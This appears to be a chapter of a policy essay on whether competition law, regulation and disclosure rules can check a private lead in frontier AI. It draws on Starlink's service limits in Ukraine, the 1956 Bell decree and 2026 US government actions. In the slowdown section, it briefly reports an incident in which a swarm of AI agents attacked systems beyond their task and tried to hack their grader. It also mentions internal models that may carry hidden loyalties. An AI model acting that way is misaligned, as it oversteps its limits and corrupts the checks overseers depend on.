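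People disagree about who gave the October order. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who trace it to the White House. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Starshield Is "Back" in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied ordering the change, and that Musk said the US military and the president decide Starshield's limits.

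Musk also gave an explanation that suggests SpaceX was responsible. In *Роль Starlink в обороне Украины*, a Ukrainian news report, he says SpaceX never allowed drone strikes over its civilian network and had just closed a loophole that Ukraine was using. He adds that the Ukrainian front would collapse immediately without Starlink, and calls this a statement of fact rather than a threat. Both explanations can be true if SpaceX changed its civilian network's rules and the government changed the rules for Starshield.

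Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that full Starlink service had returned, with stable connections at speeds above 250 miles (400 kilometres) an hour, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* (2026). The disruption had lasted more than a week.

SpaceX owes much of its position to technology. Its reusable rockets made launches cheap enough to put up thousands of satellites, and nobody else has matched that. State backing mattered too. A $1.6 billion NASA contract in 2008 rescued the company when it was nearly out of money, American regulators license its launches and radio frequencies, and the Pentagon has paid for part of Ukraine's Starlink service since 2023. SpaceX has never needed an army because it can change the service from a distance. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) points out that an army that buys a terminal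 does not control the network. A country that buys a tank, by contrast, can keep driving it until it needs spare parts.

Musk's personal power seems to have been greatest in 2022, when the US government had given no instruction. If the sources on the October order are right, SpaceX's technical lead had become a tool of American policy by 2026. The effect on Ukraine was much the same, since it could not overrule either the company or the White House. As with the East India Company, the home government had far more control over the firm than the country that depended on it did.

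Averre reports that alternatives to Starlink are arriving slowly. The Franco-British network OneWeb has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals can cost $10,000, and even a new portable one weighs about nine kilograms. The European Union doesn't expect to launch the first satellites of its own system, IRIS², until 2029, ten years after SpaceX began launching Starlink in quantity. Ukraine tested the first satellite of a planned national network in October 2026. A SpaceX rocket carried that satellite into orbit, and SpaceX will also launch OneWeb's next 32 satellites.

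Leads in AI have been far shorter, with rivals usually months behind. An army that had built its systems on Claude could probably move to GPT or Gemini much sooner than Ukraine can replace Starlink, if a model of similar quality was on sale and the army had already tested it. But a supplier can restrict a model as quickly as SpaceX slowed Ukraine's drones, and during an attack even a few weeks without it could be too long.

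## What governments, courts and access rules can do, and the precedent of the Bell System

The sixth premise is that no court, regulator or government stops the firm. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market within days. But competition law takes years to work and hardly applies to a model that nobody sells.

### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, such as agreements to fix prices, and Section 2 bans monopolising a market. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government block mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The European Union has similar rules, but it bans the "abuse" of a dominant position rather than monopolising.

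A firm does not break these rules just by being far ahead. To win a monopolisation case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power and gained or kept it by some means other than a better product, business skill or luck. Judge Learned Hand gave the reason in a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, writing that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins".

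Suppose one developer's model drafts contracts so well that nine out of ten law firms buy it, at five times what it costs to run. Charging that price is lawful in the United States, where a firm that won its monopoly fairly can charge what it likes. In the EU, an unfairly high price can itself be an abuse of dominance, though the European Commission seldom brings such cases. In either place, the developer would face legal trouble if it paid cloud companies to refuse its rivals or tried to buy the second-best developer.

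A private lead depends more on the right to refuse to sell. In a 2004 case about Verizon, the US Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. European courts sometimes order a dominant firm to supply a rival, but usually only if the rival can't manage without the product and the refusal would eliminate competition. In a February 2025 ruling on Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed this test for platforms that the owner has already opened to other companies. A model that a developer built only for its own staff would still fall under the stricter test, so the developer could refuse access to it more easily than to a model it had already shared.

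### A model with no market

Competition authorities usually start by defining a market. They ask whether a single seller of some group of products could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the authorities add that alternative to the group and ask again. They can't do this for a model that has no price and no customers.

They could look at what the firm sells instead, such as drugs or software made with the model. But they examine one market at a time. A firm with 5% of each of 100 markets, each worth $50 billion a year, would take in $250 billion a year without coming close to dominating any of them.

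The Alcoa case suggests a way to count a company's use of its own product when measuring market share. Alcoa sold some of its aluminium as raw metal and made the rest into products itself. The trial judge left out the metal Alcoa used, included recycled metal from other suppliers, and put the company's share at 33%. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand counted all of Alcoa's production and left out the recycled metal, which gave a share of more than 90%. A court could similarly count the work a developer's model does in-house. This may be harder than counting aluminium, which is the same metal whoever uses it, because an unreleased model may have no equivalent on sale to compare it with. The plaintiff would also still have to show that the firm gained or kept its position through anticompetitive conduct.

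### The Bell System decree of 1956

In the mid-twentieth century the Bell System, headed by AT&T, ran about 85% of American telephones. It bought nearly all its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor in 1947. Other equipment makers could sell little to Bell's telephone companies, which were most of the market. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

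The Defense Department opposed a break-up because Bell was building missile systems and running a nuclear weapons laboratory. The government and Bell settled in January 1956. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications and license all 7,820 of its existing patents. The licences were free to any American company except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty on future patents.

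Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so they used citations to trace later inventions. They matched each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and the same kind of technology, with the same number of citations by 1949. If a whole field boomed after 1956, both groups would gain citations, so any extra rise for Bell's patents probably came from the decree.

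Other companies cited Bell's patents about 17% more than the matched patents over the first five years. Most of the increase came from small, young companies and individual inventors. Citations are an imperfect measure because important and trivial inventions count the same, but it is hard to see why that would favour Bell's patents only after the decree.

Watzinger and colleagues found no effect within telecommunications. A company could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone exchange, but Bell's operating companies still bought their exchanges from Western Electric. Access to the patents helped inventors only in markets where Bell did not control the customers. A later study by Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting in telecommunications by American inventors rose by 19% after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984.

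### What the equivalent would be for model weights

Bell's patents were public, and a licence gave other companies permission to use what they could already read. A model's weights are secret, so a court that wanted other companies to benefit from them would have to make the developer hand something over.

| What the developer provides | What rivals gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | They can run and adapt the model themselves | Nobody can take a copy back, or be sure its safeguards stay in place |
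| Access through the developer's servers | They can use the model without buying it outright | The developer still controls prices, limits and chips |
| Permission to train on the model's answers | They can copy part of its ability | The copy is weaker, and may lose the safeguards |
| Training methods and advice | They can build the next model themselves | They need a lot of compute, and a court can't easily check that the advice is complete |

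The last of these comes closest to giving rivals lasting independence. Bell's experience supports this. In 1952, before the decree, it charged companies $25,000 each for a transistor licence and taught their engineers how to make transistors, because the patents alone were not enough.

Time is a bigger obstacle. An American patent then lasted 17 years, so many of Bell's were still useful after a seven-year lawsuit. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, so a model released by court order after seven years would be obsolete. An effective order would have to cover future models too, which would reduce the reward for building them. We can't infer much from Bell's case about how serious that loss would be, because regulators let Bell recover research costs through telephone charges.

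The missing effect in telecommunications also suggests that a rival with a copy of a developer's weights may still be unable to reach customers if the developer controls scarce chips or the software those customers already use. Companies in other industries would probably gain more from access to the weights.

### What the US government did in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to EY. A draft presidential order that leaked later that month would have given the government access for up to 90 days before a release. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the order, and that technology companies wanted the period cut to 14 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President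 Trump put off signing after the industry objected. The final order allowed 30 days of access before a release.

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026) and disclaimed any intention to license AI.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The government then restricted OpenAI's release as well, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026); OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result works like a licensing system, whatever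 the order calls it. That seems right, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional.

Anthropic took in roughly $2.5 billion in revenue in an average 20 days of that quarter, though only part of it came from the two models. The government can therefore hurt a leading developer quickly. It is less clear that such an order reduces a private lead. A firm that can't sell its model may still use it for research, and it can use the chips that served customers for that work. If rules on release are strict and there are none on internal use, a firm has one more reason to keep its best model to itself.

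In September the administration tried a gentler approach, and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring should in principle cover models that a firm never releases. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

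### Whether this only moves the power to the state

The strongest reason to worry about these powers is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems.

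In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

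The government is right that an army that depends on a model should worry if the supplier can change how the model behaves, as Ukraine's trouble with Starlink shows. But in this case the firm wanted to limit the state's power, and the state punished it for trying. If officials can decide which developers sell, and on what terms, they can favour companies that do as they ask. A government also has police and an army, which no AI developer has, so a firm's private lead could be more dangerous in the hands of a few officials than in the firm's own.

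Elections and independent courts offer some protection, and the two rulings show that judges do not always side with the government. Much also depends on which power the state takes. Officials could use an unpublished test that models must pass before sale to choose a winner, whereas requiring firms to disclose their internal models would only give officials more information. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

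### The proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the incident at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

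His plan has three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the sort of access an employee has, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to most developers and would probably sell fewer if they slowed.

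The second step is legally risky because it is an agreement between competitors. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying US subscribers and are asking for an injunction and triple damages. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month, a year's slowdown would cost them $600 million, and the companies could owe $1.8 billion after tripling.

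According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It has no leaked emails or witness, which most cases about secret agreements depend on. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that his company had already been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for some weeks.

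The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed on pace. Companies that separately decide to be careful have not broken the law, even if they praise one another for it. Working together on safety tests is also different from agreeing to release weaker products.

### Safety as a defence

The complaint does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, but if the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, those concerns may not be a defense. In 1978 an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued before the US Supreme Court that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided that question when it passed the Sherman Act.

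Rivals have misused agreements about technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both agreements held back a safer product. A pact to delay dangerous AI would aim to hold back a harmful one, but a court would have to decide whether that was its real purpose.

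In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts mostly opposed a special antitrust exemption. Several wanted the authorities to issue guidance, for example by telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One feared that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, other social goals soon would too. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the competition lawyer Miller, also argues that existing law gives developers more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

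Earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The administration was hostile to the companies' request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. A joint slowdown needs the broad exemption, because a waiver that covered only talks would leave the companies exposed to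 antitrust liability as soon as they acted on them.

A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for such a law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In November, Amodei outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without people in control.

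### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

The critics mainly suspect that the leading companies want to stop the race while they are winning. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doesn't want the company in front to set the pace. Amodei's own essay partly supports this suspicion, because it presents coordination as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

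Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a follower, and both were progressing at the same speed before the slowdown.

| Type of limit | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| Both firms halve their speed | The follower now needs eight months to reach the leader's present level |
| Only the leader halves its speed | The follower catches up after eight months |
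| Both must stop at the leader's present level | The follower catches up after four months |

A speed limit for everyone doubles the leader's lead in time but doesn't change its lead in capability. A ceiling removes both leads, unless the leader quietly collects better methods while it waits, as Larsen and colleagues feared. So the critics are right about only some slowdowns. In practice, a speed limit might not double the lead in time, because followers could keep copying at their old pace. High compliance costs could also keep newcomers out under any of the three rules.

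There is a case for slowing AI development whatever one thinks of the leading firms. If AI speeds up AI research, one firm could move beyond its rivals' reach before any government noticed. Racing also pushes firms to spend less on security and testing. Unlike a limit on releases, a limit on automated research would act on the feedback loop that could widen a private lead.

If Amodei is even roughly right about the dangers, a somewhat more entrenched oligopoly seems worth accepting for a year or two of slower progress, since courts and regulators can deal with it later. But this argument supports a slowdown set by law, with limits at least as strict for the leader as for its followers, and gives little support to a private pact among four companies.

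### Making firms sell what they use

Cotra proposes a rule that a developer may not use a model internally unless it also offers the model for sale. This would directly limit a private lead. If a rival could buy the model that Anthropic's researchers use, it could do its own research with it, and Anthropic would have to stay ahead by other means.

Such a rule would need a limit on prices. Otherwise, a developer whose model costs $5 per million tokens to run could comply by offering it to outsiders at $5,000, a price at which nobody would buy it. The Bell decree dealt with a similar problem by requiring reasonable royalties on future patents, but a regulator would find it much harder to work out a reasonable price for a model whose costs change every few months. The regulator would also have to stop a firm from refusing outsiders by saying that its chips were fully booked.

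The most serious objection to Cotra's rule is safety. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had the same tool. A strict version of the rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell the model to everyone or to stop using it. Selling only to vetted customers would be safer, but the developer could use the vetting to exclude competitors, so an outside body would have to decide who qualified.

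Research also constantly produces half-finished models. If developers had to sell every one, they would do less testing or a lot of paperwork. A better rule might apply only after staff had relied on a model for, say, 60 days. That would allow time for tests and still prevent a lead of many months. It would somewhat weaken the incentive to innovate, though firms would still earn money from selling their best models.

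### AI that obeys the law before the company

Cotra also suggests requiring developers to train their models to put the law above the company's wishes. A model trained this way would refuse to help an executive defraud investors or hide weapons from the government. It could replace part of the check that employees provide today, which would be useful if AI did most of a firm's work.

Whether a model refuses a request depends on how it was trained. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they have trained to comply with any request. A rule that covers only the models a firm sells would not apply to these. Outsiders would also need enough access to check models for hidden loyalties, and nobody has a reliable test for those.

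The law is also often unclear. Two American courts reached opposite conclusions about closely related designations of Anthropic, and a model that had to obey the law could not have known in August which view would prevail. Perhaps it should refuse to help only with clear and serious crimes, but a firm can become dominant without committing any. A law-abiding AI can help it outcompete everyone, lobby Congress and buy most of the world's chips.

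### What the law makes firms disclose

Every other remedy depends on someone outside the firm knowing that the model exists. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps. The rules often leave unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. Firms assess a model at fixed times, although staff may change it every day. And regulators must rely on what the firm tells them, since an internal model has no customers, reviews or complaints.

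| Rules | Is internal use covered? | What officials receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once the model is part of a working system | A general account of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed test results are due only for models on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | A confidential risk summary every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | No definition of "extensive", and no independent check |
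| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on the same terms, for models with a link to the state | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The register doesn't list their internal models |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Only partly, since its ban on unsafe deployment applies to release | Code, data and weights on request | Officials have to know whom to ask |

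California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

How well the European rules cover a hidden model depends on a reading of the AI Act that no court has ruled on. Under the Act, a model should count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use. Kwon and Casper think most serious internal use would qualify, in which case the developer might owe the detailed report as well.

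The quarterly summaries in the two state laws are the most promising of these rules, but they are slow. A firm could start using a much stronger model just after one summary and not mention it until the next, three months later. By then most of a four-month lead would be over, or the firm would already have used it. The summaries also leave out the underlying test results, so an official who doubts a summary has little to check it against.

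Kwon and Casper suggest that a duty to report could begin when staff come to rely on a model for important work, whatever the firm calls it. This is the right idea, but the firm would decide what counts as reliance. The duty could instead begin once a model has used a set amount of compute internally, which is much easier to verify. That threshold would cover some harmless models that a firm runs constantly, and it could miss a dangerous one that runs for a single afternoon.

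Regulators would learn more from on-site inspectors than from any report. The United States stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, but it does so voluntarily and could stop.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2.4 billion at Anthropic's run rate at the end of October. Regulators can impose either fine only if someone discovers the violation, and with an internal model that person will probably be an employee. California's law protects employees who report a model's risks, but only if their job is to deal with those risks. New York's law has no such protection.
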